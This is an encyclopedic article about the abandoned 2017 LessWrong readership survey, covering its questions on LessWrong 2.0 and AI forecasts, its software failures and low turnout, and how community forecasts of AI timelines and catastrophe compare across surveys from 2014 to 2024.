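# The 2017 LessWrong Survey

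## What was the 2017 LessWrong survey, and why was it run?

The 2017 LessWrong Survey was an online questionnaire for readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that hosted much of the early writing about the risks of advanced AI. According to LessWrong's *Surveys* page, a user called ingres posted it on 13 September 2017. The announcement, *2017 LessWrong Survey* (2017), gave 15 October as the closing date, but ingres gave up on the survey before then because of software faults. *HOWTO* (2017), a post-mortem ingres wrote in early October, reports about 300 completed responses. No published results have been found.

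The survey is part of a series that began in 2009, and it ran during the weeks when a small team was preparing to replace the old site with LessWrong 2.0. Both facts are relevant to why ingres ran it.

### The site and its surveys

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about reasoning on a group blog with Robin Hanson, founded LessWrong in March 2009. He brought over his old essays as its first material, arranged in thematic series called the Sequences, and other people could then post and comment too. Readers voted contributions up or down, and the votes a user received added up to a score called karma. Scott Alexander, who wrote there as Yvain, was one of the early regulars. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, has a short history of LessWrong.

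Yvain ran LessWrong's first survey in 2009, and 166 people took it. Four more followed between 2011 and 2014, each with over a thousand respondents, according to *2022 Survey Results*.

The format changed little. Yvain posted a link to a long form, and volunteers filled it in, receiving only a point or two of karma for saying so in the comments. The early questions covered age, education, politics, religion, relationships and moral views. Respondents then estimated a series of probabilities, the part that most distinguishes these surveys from an ordinary readership poll. In 2011 they gave percentage chances that God exists, that people frozen after death will eventually be revived, and that anyone then living would reach the age of one thousand. For a calibration question, they gave the date of a work by Isaac Newton and their confidence in the answer. Such questions test whether people who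 feel 80% sure of something are right about 80% of the time.

Some respondents did not much trust these numbers. One complained in 2011 that no meaningful figure lies between "extremely unlikely" and "impossible". Another reader noticed that the form mentioned the year 2100 before it asked when the Singularity (the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence) would come, which might bias answers towards 2100. In response, Yvain changed the form after the first 104 entries and announced where the change occurred, so that anyone with the data could compare the answers before and after it.

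Yvain would post the results a few weeks after a survey closed, with a count and a percentage for every answer. *2012 Survey Results*, for example, lists 880 respondents (74.3%) as atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual. Liberals made up 36%, libertarians 30.3%, socialists 27.5% and conservatives 3%. Yvain also released the raw data, leaving out people who had asked for privacy, and readers analyzed it themselves.

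When a user asked under the 2017 announcement what the survey was for, the first reply said it was mostly curiosity. The reply added that the figures were also useful against critics, since someone who called the site full of reactionaries could be shown how liberal its users said they were. But the percentages describe only the people who chose to respond, who may differ from the readers who did not, so they are limited evidence about the site's users as a whole.

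### The diaspora and the 2016 survey

Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction and Alexander started a blog, Slate Star Codex, where he published most of his new work. By 2015, according to the EA Forum, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been. Alexander later wrote on Reddit that Yudkowsky had made decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of a single philosophy, and that without him the site read like a bulletin board of other people's hobbies. He also said that its subjects attracted cranks and that the norm against political argument was poorly enforced. In his account, the better writers left for their own blogs, Tumblr or Facebook, so newcomers were left talking to each other, which gave everyone else another reason to stay away. Users came to call these scattered blogs, chatrooms and groups the diaspora.

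Alexander ran no LessWrong survey after 2014, and the organiser who revived the census in *2022 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2023) knew of none in 2015. ingres took over in 2016 with a survey that began as market research for a website ingres was building for much the same audience. A collaborator with his own plans for a second LessWrong suggested turning the research into the overdue annual survey, so many of the questions were about what was wrong with LessWrong and what people would want from a successor.

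The user Elo announced the 2016 survey in *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016). Its particular aim that year was to glimpse "the size and shape" of the diaspora, so Elo asked readers to pass the link to friends in related circles. The survey was based on Alexander's 2014 questionnaire. Respondents chose whether their answers went into the public data file, and the organisers promised to shuffle the rows and remove dates and IP addresses. Elo told people to set aside 25 minutes, but the median respondent took nearly 40.

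ingres published the results in parts, the second of which dealt with the site and its possible successors. It made grim reading for anyone fond of the place. Of those who answered, 84.6% had not commented on LessWrong once that year, a figure ingres called "a pretty damning portrait" of the site's vitality. It is a little less damning than it looks. More than half of the respondents (54.4%) had never registered an account, up 19 points on 2014, and a survey that goes out of its way to reach people elsewhere will naturally find people who are elsewhere. The question about where respondents were active is better evidence. Of the 1,950 people who answered it, 832 were active on Slate Star Codex, 353 on LessWrong itself and 350 in the rationalist corner of Tumblr.

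ingres did not ask people directly why they had left. The nearest thing was a set of free-text questions about the site's problems, at its peak and in 2016, which ingres then sorted by hand into categories. For the peak years the commonest complaints about the site's philosophy were narrow scholarship (20 mentions) and arrogance (16), followed by too much theory and a lack of rigour with 14 each. On the community side, people found it unwelcoming or too theoretical (12 each) and prone to groupthink (11). These are small numbers from a rough sorting, as ingres warned, and they lean one way, because ingres had forgotten to ask what was good about the place. Complaints about the site as it stood in 2016 ran along similar lines, with many more people simply remarking that it was dead.

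The questions about a successor to LessWrong had fixed answers and far more respondents, roughly 1,300 to 1,500 each. People said whether they wanted the successor to have more of a given trait than LessWrong, the same amount, or less.

| Trait of a successor site | More | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ideas against data | 78.3% | 20.6% | 1.1% |
| Attention to outside sources | 70.9% | 28.2% | 0.9% |
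| Involvement of experts | 55.6% | 42.7% | 1.7% |
| Focus on real-world action | 53.8% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| Focus on self-improvement | 50.7% | 40.2% | 9.1% |
| Academic or formal style | 31.9% | 56.3% | 11.8% |
| Politics | 22.8% | 53.3% | 23.9% |
| Focus on AI | 12.6% | 56.3% | 31.1% |

ingres read this as a call for a more practical and more empirical site with less about AI. The first part holds up well. The second is shakier, since a majority wanted the amount of AI left as it was, although those who did want a change mostly wanted less.

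When asked whether they would come back to LessWrong, 33.8% of respondents said yes, 12.5% said yes under certain conditions, and 13.1% said no. The other 668 (40.6%) said they had never left, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 353 active users. ingres suspected that many of them thought the question was about the community rather than the website. Counting people who went to LessWrong meetups explained much of the difference, but about a quarter of the 668 remained unaccounted for.

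Respondents who named conditions for returning mostly wanted more to read, which ingres summed up as "Content, content, content." No software improvement would make up for having nothing to read. ingres also warned that, past a certain point, reviving a dying site amounts to founding it again, and that people who could not have founded it should think hard before they try.

### LessWrong 2.0 in September 2017

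Vaniver, a long-standing user, proposed a LessWrong 2.0 in a 2015 post and took on organising the work, but by Vaniver's own account lacked some of the skills and never had the time. The project picked up in 2017 when Oliver Habryka joined and began coding for most of the day. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, posted in mid-September, Vaniver credited Habryka with most of the progress and named Eric Rogstad, Harmanas Chopra, Ben Pace and Raymond Arnold as helpers. The project had modest funding of $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Rogstad.

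Habryka based his case for the project partly on Anna Salamon's argument that the community had a real chance of helping with problems such as AI safety, but only if its members could think cumulatively. She believed this required a shared conversation in which people had read the same things and answered each other's objections. Because Facebook threads vanish within a week, Habryka wanted a site that archived good writing and kept showing it to readers for years. He also planned to hide weak posts from general readers until other users had promoted them, give more weight to votes from people with high karma, and give moderators proper tools against trolls and fake accounts. The old software hindered all of this. The team recalled in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017) that almost every developer who had tried to contribute to it gave up.

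The team wrote new software, loaded a copy of the old site's database into it and ran a closed trial at a separate address, lesserwrong.com. Vaniver announced that anyone would be able to open an account from Wednesday 20 September. According to an update that day, access would be available by 4 p.m. Pacific time. A developer later confirmed in the comments that the page had been working since then, apart from some bugs and a number of password emails that never arrived.

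The team had promised a vote before the new site took over the old address. Only users who already had more than 1,000 karma in mid-September could vote. The beta lasted longer than planned, and Vaniver did not call the vote until March 2018, in *Leaving beta*. The alternative to migration was to freeze the old site as a static archive. Keeping the old site running as before was not an option, because regulars had come to see it as "an abandoned ghost town" that put newcomers off, and the company that hosted it was struggling to keep the ageing code secure.

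Of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to migrate and 15 to archive. *LW Migration Announcement* reports this as 87% in favour and schedules the switch for the evening of 22 March. Fewer than a third of eligible users voted, and not everyone who voted to migrate did so because they liked the new site. One user chose migration because archiving would stop authors from editing their old posts. Another chose neither option because they wanted to migrate later, after the team had fixed the comment editor, and the vote didn't offer that choice.

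### What ingres wanted to know

All of that was still six months away when ingres opened the 2017 survey. The survey was never the new team's project. A request for questions had gone up in April, about a month before Habryka started work in earnest, and a comment under Vaniver's September post explained that the person running the survey had "kindly added some questions about LW 2.0" but had no direct part in the work.

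The announcement gives the purpose: "This year we're interested in community response to the LessWrong 2.0 initiative." In 2016 ingres had sought out the people who had left, whereas the 2017 survey, according to *HOWTO*, "was focused on LessWrong's recovery and revitalization". ingres also fixed faults in the 2016 questionnaire, restored some items that had gone missing from it, and cut others to make room for new ones.

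The survey was also the only formal way for most readers to be heard, since few had enough karma to vote. One respondent wrote afterwards that they had taken it to ask the team to change as little as possible. But the timing limited how informative such answers could be. ingres had counted nearly 200 responses by 15 September, five days before the new site opened, so a large share of the people who gave their view of LessWrong 2.0 were judging a plan for a site they could not yet use.

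## What did it ask about AI and about the new site?

No copy of the questionnaire seems to have survived. The announcement linked to it, but the link went dead when ingres closed the survey. The remaining source is the comment thread under *2017 LessWrong Survey*, where respondents queried particular questions and ingres replied. The most useful comment came from a user called gjm, who worked through the form and listed objections by number, from question 10 to question 127. According to ingres, the survey had fewer than 150 questions.

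The only evidence about individual questions therefore comes from comments, which usually paraphrase them. Ingres made the new questionnaire by revising the 2016 one, so the older version helps to fill the gaps. Its wording appears in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), the part of the results on politics, the future and charity. The topics there are, in order, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), genetic modification, automation and global catastrophe. gjm's numbers follow the same order, so ingres probably kept much of that block.

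| Question | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | LessWrong 2.0 as a community initiative | One phrase, quoted by gjm |
| 32 | Importance of raising general sanity | Full wording, quoted by another user |
| 33 | Whether a well-known host would draw people to a plain forum | ingres's explanation |
| 36 | A tick-list with room for comments | gjm's complaint and ingres's repair |
| 71–72 | Mathematical work on friendly AI; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | gjm's paraphrase |
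| 100 onwards | Machines replacing people in occupations | gjm's objection; ingres on where the items came from |
| 108 | Whether cryonics will work | gjm's objection |
| 115 onwards | Genetic modification of one's child | gjm's objection |
| 124 | The "end of work" | gjm's objection |
| 127 | The likeliest catastrophe | gjm's objection |
| Unknown | Numerical probabilities of AI risk | One respondent's remark |

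The thread also mentions questions on relationships, SAT scores, mental health and skills. Question 52 asked people with a history of depression whether they would still qualify for a diagnosis. The 2016 survey had found what ingres called "somewhat horrifying" rates, and ingres wanted to know how many of those people had since recovered. At least some of the usual personal questions came before those about the new site, since question 10 was about relationships, though one respondent, commenting under *HOWTO*, remembered the survey as starting with the site.

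### The new site

Roughly questions 27 to 36 were about LessWrong and its replacement. The phrase "as a community initiative" in question 27 puzzled gjm, who thought that a few people were building the new site and that most of the community could see little of it and had little say in it.

We know the wording of question 32 because a user called efenj copied it out to ask about it. efenj gave no number, but gjm's remarks on question 32 fit it exactly. Respondents had to say whether it was "fundamentally important" to them that the rationality movement ever produce "a measurable increase in general sanity". A note in brackets explained that this meant they would probably leave if someone proved conclusively that the movement never would.

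The bracketed part about leaving made the answers hard to interpret. gjm would have been disappointed by such a proof but would have stayed, having other reasons to like the community. efenj asked how to answer if you thought the goal was fundamentally important and worth attempting, but unlikely to succeed. ingres said to answer yes, and efenj replied that the part about leaving had been misleading. Some of the people who answered no may therefore have cared a good deal about general sanity.

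Question 33 showed a picture of a forum called CafeChesscourt and listed some "celebrity users", people well known in the community. Respondents said whether they would use such a forum if one of these people ran it and posted there regularly. gjm thought it "bonkers" to judge a forum only by its host's name. ingres explained that CafeChesscourt was a useful control because its owners had put almost no effort into its software. If people would follow a favourite writer even there, then software matters less than who else is there. When the right person asked, people did join Tumblr, a site many of them reviled.

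That was worth knowing while a team was spending months on new software. But gjm had answered a weaker question, whether the host's name would be reason enough to take a look, and suspected that others had too. A count of the answers would have mixed people who would only take a look at a forum with people who would settle there.

gjm also objected to what seemed to be the assumption behind this group of questions, that LessWrong mainly needed a better forum. In gjm's view the main problems were social. The example was a political fanatic whose sustained misbehaviour the site had struggled to deal with. Poor software, and a server controlled by people with little stake in the site, had made it harder to respond, but the trouble was the behaviour itself. ingres agreed that many people made this assumption and said that question 33 was there to test it. The disagreement with the LessWrong 2.0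 team was smaller than it sounds, too, since Habryka wanted new software partly to give moderators better tools.

### Friendly AI, work and catastrophe

Friendly AI is the community's name for advanced AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare. Judging by gjm's paraphrase, question 71 asked whether mathematical research was a worthwhile way to pursue it, and question 72 asked whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, was doing that research well. gjm suggested first asking how important friendly AI research was at all. Without that question, someone who thinks the problem is imaginary would answer question 71 the same way as someone who thinks it is urgent but expects more from experiments than from proofs.

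The numerical questions about AI risk are the hardest to identify because nobody quoted their wording. One respondent wrote that they should have been optional because their own views were so weak, and ingres replied that every question except the first two was optional. The probability questions in the 2016 results covered topics such as quantum mechanics, aliens, God and cryonics, but not AI specifically, so ingres had presumably added these. They may instead have belonged to the AI Progress section, which ingres took from elsewhere.

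gjm objected to several questions that offered a simple choice where a probability would have been more informative. Question 124 probably repeated a yes-or-no question from 2016, "Do you think the 'end of work' would be a good thing?" gjm could imagine versions that would be a big win and others that would be a disaster. On question 108, gjm suspected that most people who had signed up for cryonics thought it probably wouldn't work. The 2016 results support this, since only 14 of the 48 respondents who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork answered yes when asked whether cryonics as currently practised would work.

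The same complaint applied more strongly to question 127. The 2016 version of the catastrophe question asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out over 90% of humanity before 2100. The options were eight named disasters, including unfriendly AI, and "other". gjm pointed out that the choice hardly matters if someone puts the chance of any of them at one in a million.

ingres agreed with many, even most, of gjm's points, but thought people would get frustrated and give up if they had to supply a probability every time. It was a fair worry with a form this long. ingres added that whoever analyzed the data could look at a respondent's other answers. That would help with question 127 if ingres had kept another 2016 item, which asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe on that scale. An analyst could then set aside the people who thought the danger negligible.

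Even so, the two answers together would leave a wide range for a respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and picks unfriendly AI as the most likely cause could put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about 2% to 20%, because the most likely of nine options must account for at least a ninth of the total.

gjm also wanted a "don't know" option for questions 31 and 122. ingres often left neutral options out on purpose, on the grounds that choosing is hard work and people will take an easy way out even when they lean one way. This makes sense for respondents who have an opinion and would rather not work it out. It does nothing for people with no basis for an opinion, and they were the ones gjm had in mind for question 31. They could skip the question, but a blank is difficult to interpret. ingres had met this problem in 2016, when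 the form told people to leave a question about mass unemployment blank if they thought it would never happen. Afterwards ingres could not tell them from people who had simply missed the question.

When gjm's list of suggestions appeared, ingres thought it would be unfair to make people who had already responded start again for the sake of better wording. Yvain had changed the 2011 form partway through, but ingres saved the suggestions for the next survey and made only fixes that didn't change the questions. For example, on 15 September ingres fixed question 36 so that people could comment on boxes they left unticked.

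### The AI Progress section

gjm's remarks on question 100 and its neighbours were about machines taking over human jobs. For many occupations, gjm thought, the biggest barrier would not be intelligence, "even discounting cases where being nonhuman is as such an obstacle". A machine that replaced an opera singer would have to look and sound human, because the work itself requires it. ingres answered that the questions in this section came straight from "an associated study" and that the only thing to do was to copy them faithfully.

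ingres didn't name the study. It was probably the survey of machine learning researchers that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which came out in May, four months before the LessWrong survey. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, from the research group where Katja Grace worked, has the original wording. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines could do it without help, better than people and at lower cost. Respondents were to ignore any respect in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

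gjm's comment uses the words "occupations" and "feasibility" and sets aside the same special cases, which would be a strange coincidence if ingres had copied from somewhere else. The definitions in the paper itself leave out the instructions about juries and feasibility, so ingres would have needed the full list of questions, which Grace had linked to by June. The match still falls short of proof. "Associated" suggests some tie between the study and the LessWrong survey, and another team could have borrowed the same wording. In any case ingres can have used only part of the researchers' questionnaire. Question 92 was about politics and question 108 about cryonics, which leaves room for fifteen questions at most.

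In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They wrote to all 1,634 and received 352 replies (21%). The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. The team compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and called the differences small, although respondents had spent less time in the field on average (8.6 years against 11.1).

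Most respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only within 122 years.

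These forecasts are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers put it more than 70 years later. Their answers also depended on whether they were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability or the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. Half were asked each way. The table shows simple medians from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), so the figures differ somewhat from the averaged curves in the paper.

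| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace truck drivers | 10 | 75% |
| Machines can replace retail salespeople | 13.5 | 60% |
| Machines can replace surgeons | 30 | 20% |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labour | 90 | 0.01% |
| High-level machine intelligence | 40 | 10% |

Grace (2017) noted in *Some survey results!* that the chances within 20 years in the last two rows differ by a factor of a thousand. People who gave probabilities for fixed dates also tended to expect things to happen later. For high-level machine intelligence, the half who named years put a 50% chance at 40 years away, while the half who gave probabilities thought it 30% likely by then. No commenter on the LessWrong survey said which form ingres copied.

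The researchers were hopeful about high-level machine intelligence but had reservations. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be extremely good and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). While 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, 12% wanted less.

A later survey in the same series gave earlier dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts collected from 2,778 researchers in late 2023, which gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A year earlier the date had been 2060, almost the same as in 2016. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, still about 70 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence.

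The 2024 paper offers several possible reasons for the gap. Respondents forecast the automation of four jobs before forecasting that of labour as a whole, and thinking through examples may have made them more cautious. They may have considered adoption despite the instruction not to. Or they may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, which is close to what gjm had in mind with the opera singer.

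## Why did so few people answer, and what happened to the data?

The survey had technical problems within its first hour. ingres posted it late on the evening of 12 September Pacific time (13 September in UTC, which LessWrong uses) and logged the first repair about half an hour later. Links to questionnaires on YourMorals, a site where people take psychology surveys and save their results, had been taking respondents away from the page. The next evening ingres fixed a worse fault, which wiped the form whenever someone pressed Enter in a text box. One user had run into it after typing a country missing from the list. Another respondent reported in the comments under *2017 LessWrong Survey* that they had somehow submitted the form before reaching the end.

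Responses still came in quickly at first. ingres had nearly 200 by 15 September, but only about 300 when the survey closed roughly three weeks later. The slowdown alone doesn't indicate a problem, because most people who answer these surveys do so early. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 172 of that year's 186 responses came in the first week.

Then one day ingres found that most people who opened the survey were seeing a false message, "Your responses cannot be saved". LimeSurvey, the program behind the survey, should have shown it only to people who had problems with their browser cookies. Turnout was already low and the survey had kept having faults, so ingres took it down.

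*HOWTO: Screw Up The LessWrong Survey and Bring Great Shame To Your Family* doesn't give the date the survey closed, but a reader who wanted to share the link with Russian users found the survey gone with ten days left to run, so it had closed by about 5 October. ingres apologised for having been "distracted by life" and posted the explanation, *HOWTO*, on the evening of 7 October, Pacific time.

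### How far turnout fell

The table lists the number of responses and the number of comments under each year's announcement. Many of those comments came from people saying they had taken the survey, so they give a rough idea of how many respondents were still active on the site.

| Year | Responses | Comments under the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 61 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 699 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 736 |
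| 2013 | 1,636 | 620 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 728 |
| 2016 | 3,083 (over 1,600 completed) | 273 |
| 2017 | about 300 completed | 75 |

Completed responses fell by about four-fifths between the 2016 and 2017 surveys, a very large drop for a year and a half. The drop looks like nine-tenths when the 2017 total is compared with the 2016 figure of 3,083, but that figure includes people who started the questionnaire and gave up.

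Activity on LessWrong had already been declining. Comments fell by more than 60% between 2014 and 2016, yet the number of completed survey responses held up, so the 2016 survey must have reached people who no longer commented much on the site. Those people did not respond in 2017. The number who did, about 300, is close to the 353 respondents in 2016 who described themselves as active on LessWrong, which is about what one would expect if the 2017 survey reached few people beyond the site's regulars.

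### Testing ingres's explanations

ingres was not sure why turnout had collapsed but had "a hunch", and blamed the survey's name, its software, its poor promotion and its length. Apart from the software faults, which ingres saw at first hand, the evidence was mostly informal interviews with people who had not taken part. *HOWTO* doesn't say how many there were or how ingres chose them. At least some were in a chatroom for readers of Slate Star Codex, so they may not have had much in common with people who had drifted away altogether.

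The survey's name affected turnout, in ingres's view. The 2016 survey was called the LessWrong Diaspora Survey, and Scott Alexander, the blogger Ozy Frantz and others linked to it from their own blogs, some without being asked. For 2017 ingres dropped the word "Diaspora" because the new survey was about reviving the site. People in the Slate Star Codex chatroom who had read the Sequences then told ingres that the survey wasn't about them, because they had no connection with LessWrong.

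That is direct evidence that the name put some people off, but its effect is hard to separate from that of promotion. In 2016 Elo had asked readers to pass the link to friends in related circles, whatever the survey was called. In 2017 nobody made a comparable effort. Neither Alexander nor the smaller blogs linked to the survey, and it never reached Main, the more prominent of LessWrong's two sections. Many of the people ingres interviewed had not heard of it, and neither had two people who replied to *HOWTO*, one of whom usually looked out for it.

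Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports 5,500 responses to a survey that Alexander had asked his blog's readers to take in January 2017. The LessWrong survey could not have expected nearly that many, because asking your own readers on your own blog is much easier than getting them to visit someone else's dying forum. But a link from Alexander would have put the LessWrong survey in front of thousands of people who had recently shown that they would fill in a long form. This fits the experience of a later organiser, who saw responses rise and fall in 2023 as he had the survey advertised in one place after another.

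The survey opened at a bad time. Two days later, Habryka posted his long plan for LessWrong 2.0, which drew 296 comments, and the open beta began the following week. Regulars then had two versions of the site to read. One person copied their reply to the post-mortem over from the old site and asked where people should comment in the meantime.

The survey's length probably put some people off, but it can't account for most of the drop in responses since 2016. Length was the most common complaint in the interviews, and even respondents who enjoyed the survey remarked on it. ingres thought it had been a mistake to put all the questions on a single page, because people could see at once how much work lay ahead. But the 2016 survey was also long, and more than 1,600 people finished it. ingres described the single page as a return to an earlier format, presumably Yvain's, and Yvain had got over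 a thousand responses four times in a row. Some people may also have blamed the length because it was an easy reason to give for not taking part.

ingres did not publish how many people started the 2017 survey but gave up partway, a number that would help explain why so few answered. In 2016, nearly half of those who started did not finish. A much higher share in 2017 would mean the form was driving people away, while a similar share would mean most of the missing respondents had never opened it.

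In 2016, ingres chose LimeSurvey to avoid giving people's answers to personal questions to Google, whose free survey tool Yvain had used. Few other survey programs could be run on one's own server. On a wiki page about building a replacement, last edited in February 2018, a user called Hypothesis and others complained that LimeSurvey took well over ten seconds to load a survey, its default design was awful, and its report generator didn't fully work.

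All of this had been true in 2016 as well, but by 2017 the friend who hosted the survey, on equipment in his basement, no longer had time to deal with faults as they came up, and ingres was busier too. The effective altruism movement's survey also used LimeSurvey in 2017, according to McGeoch and Hurford (2017), and its volunteers went on to publish a series of results, so the program was usable by people with time to maintain it. ingres believed each small fault lost a few more respondents, which is plausible, though nobody could say how many.

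### Was it a failure at all?

Not everyone who replied agreed that ingres had done anything wrong. One of the 300 wrote that they would not have thought the survey was "screwed up" if ingres hadn't said so. They found the low turnout unsurprising and thought it might simply reveal something true about LessWrong that saddened ingres. Another reader said that a LessWrong survey could no longer be as good as the early ones, because the community had changed so much and the site had become much less central to it. gwern, a long-standing user who had once meant to take over the survey from Yvain, now doubted that it was worth doing, because its respondents probably had little overlap with those of 2009.

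They were right about the long decline, as the comment counts show. But the community was already scattered in 2016, when five times as many people completed the survey. Dispersal explains why a post on LessWrong was no longer enough to reach people, but the missing promotion is the best explanation available for the sharp drop from 2016 to 2017.

A member of the LessWrong 2.0 team raised a different objection, about the surveys' purpose. This person had worked full-time in community building for two and a half years and claimed to be among the twenty or so people who had used the data most to make decisions, but had usually found it disappointing. It did not help organisers of effective altruism conferences decide where to hold the next one, or estimate how much money a fellowship might raise, because the survey did not measure how involved people were. It did not distinguish someone who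 had merely seen the philosopher Peter Singer in the news from someone whose friends were all effective altruists.

The team member thought the 2017 questionnaire had too many questions that would be "nice to have" answered and too few that anyone needed answered. They wanted to settle on three or four core questions before any further push, and offered to spend two or three hours promoting the survey once that was done. They admitted they had been too busy to promote it the first time, and suspected that the lack of publicity had kept the number of responses down.

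Such a list would have given busy people a better reason to take part, but the survey would still have been long. The older questions were valuable largely because they were repeated each year, and several groups wanted sections of their own. ingres's solution was to split the survey into parts that people could log in and take one at a time, as on YourMorals. The team member had a similar long-term idea, which was to build the survey into LessWrong itself and let respondents link their answers to their accounts, so that they wouldn't have to enter the same details every year.

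### What became of the data

ingres saw three ways to rescue the 2017 survey, and none was attractive. Moving it to Google Forms meant retyping about 150 questions by hand. Repairing LimeSurvey and trying another host risked more of the same, and ingres couldn't easily share the work, because anyone with permission to edit the survey could also read people's answers. The remaining choice was to stop there and analyze what had come in. "N=300 is nothing to sneeze at," ingres wrote.

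One reader offered hosting, another offered to retype the questions, and a third offered money, which ingres turned down because the real shortage was volunteers' time. Several advised ingres to end the survey. The reader who offered hosting doubted that the survey could change platforms partway through without spoiling the results.

Some saved answers may also have been incomplete. ingres assured people that their information was safe if they had pressed "submit", but one respondent, who had filled in the form over two sessions, had found that the copy they downloaded at the end lacked their long written answers. They had assumed the download was faulty but now suggested that ingres check, and the thread contains no reply.

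In the same thread, a commenter who had compiled the turnout figures for earlier years noted that nobody had yet published the 2017 results, and hoped that someone would, since "300 beats zero". ingres never published them. The LessWrong survey did not run in 2018 or 2019. In April 2018 ingres posted *Survey* (2018), a Google Forms questionnaire that asked rationalists and effective altruists what skills, money and project ideas they could offer.

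When other people later tried to revive the series, they had no 2017 data to work with. In November 2022, a commenter on *2022 LessWrong Census?* suggested repeating the most valuable 2017 questions to see how the community had changed, which would have required the 2017 answers for comparison. Two months later, the organiser of *2022 Less Wrong Census/Survey* asked readers for copies of the public data from six surveys, including 2017, because the old links were dead. He had recovered only the 2014 and 2016 files. Nobody in the thread produced the 2017 file, and it is not clear that ingres ever released one.

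In 2023 Ben Pace, by then one of the site's administrators, wrote, "One user made a mess of it in 2017 and the survey died." He meant the annual tradition more than the data. He argued that a survey that asks thousands of people for their time is only worth their effort if most of them take part, and that when it flops they are less willing to trust the next organiser.

Another search for the results found neither a write-up nor a data file. LessWrong's list of survey posts has results for every year the survey ran from 2009 to 2024 except 2017. Data files for 2009 and 2011 to 2014 are still online. For 2017, later organisers have been able to give only the figure in ingres's post-mortem, "about 300". Some answers may survive privately, since respondents could print their own after submitting them and at least one person saved a copy.

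## What did LessWrong surveys find about AI before and after 2017?

The 2017 answers are unpublished, so they can't be compared with those from other years, but the surveys before and after 2017 allow some comparison. Three of their questions relate to AI: when the Singularity will happen, which catastrophe is most likely, and how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without losing more than 90% of its people.

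The table starts with the last survey Alexander ran, whose figures are in *2014 Survey Results*, and ends with the most recent one with published results. The last column gives the mean answer.

| Survey | Median Singularity year | Chose unfriendly AI as likeliest catastrophe | Chance of reaching 2100 without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2090 | 16.2% | 72.1% |
| 2016 | 2080 | 17.2% | 76.3% |
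| 2022 | 2042.5 | no result | 59.2% |
| 2023 | 2040 | no result | 57.6% |
| 2024 | 2040 | no result | 61.3% (wording changed) |

### The date of the Singularity

Respondents to the Singularity question were told to assume that the Singularity will happen and to give the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. Anyone who thought it too unlikely to assume could leave the answer blank, so the figures exclude the firmest sceptics. In 2016 the median of 1,233 answers was 2080, and the most common answer was 2100.

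The mean that year was about 81 quadrillion, almost entirely because one person answered one hundred quintillion (a 1 followed by twenty zeros). The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so that joke affects it no more than a sincere guess of 2300 would. Alexander had remarked in 2014 that the mean depended almost entirely on which silly answers he deleted, while the median hardly ever changed. According to *2022 Survey Results*, removing three outliers lowered the mean from 9476 to 2059 but moved the median by only half a year.

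The forecasts were stable from 2011 to 2016, with the latest quarter of the answers beginning at 2150 in all five surveys. After the gap in the series, the median was almost forty years earlier. About a quarter of those who answered in 2014 gave 2060 or an earlier year, compared with about three quarters in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

When Screwtape, the user who has run the surveys since 2022, saw the change in a chart, he suspected a mistake in his own calculations and checked some of the old results. The question's wording had barely changed, apart from the advice on when to leave the answer blank. His explanation was that someone looking back over the previous five years in 2016 would have seen few rapid public advances in AI, whereas by 2023 the last five years felt like "a wild ride".

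That is plausible, and the timing fits, since the survey labelled 2022 ran in early 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the surveys can't show whether opinion shifted then or had been shifting since 2017, because the only survey in between, in 2020, had 61 respondents.

In 2023 Screwtape also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do. The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median for the Singularity. Thirty-one people answered 2023 or earlier, and he conceded that, given the question's wording, those who said it had already happened had a point.

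The 2024 answers also puzzled him because he thought forecasts should converge as the date approached. Since 2022, the first quartile had moved from 2035 to 2032, while the third quartile had stayed at 2060. Forecasts can remain spread out, though, if people disagree about whether current methods will succeed at all.

### Unfriendly AI and other catastrophes

In 2016, 271 of the 1,577 people (17.2%) who answered the question about catastrophes thought unfriendly AI was the most likely one, even though LessWrong is known for worrying about AI. Unfriendly AI came third, behind engineered pandemics (22.5%) and nuclear war (20.6%) and just ahead of environmental collapse (16.0%).

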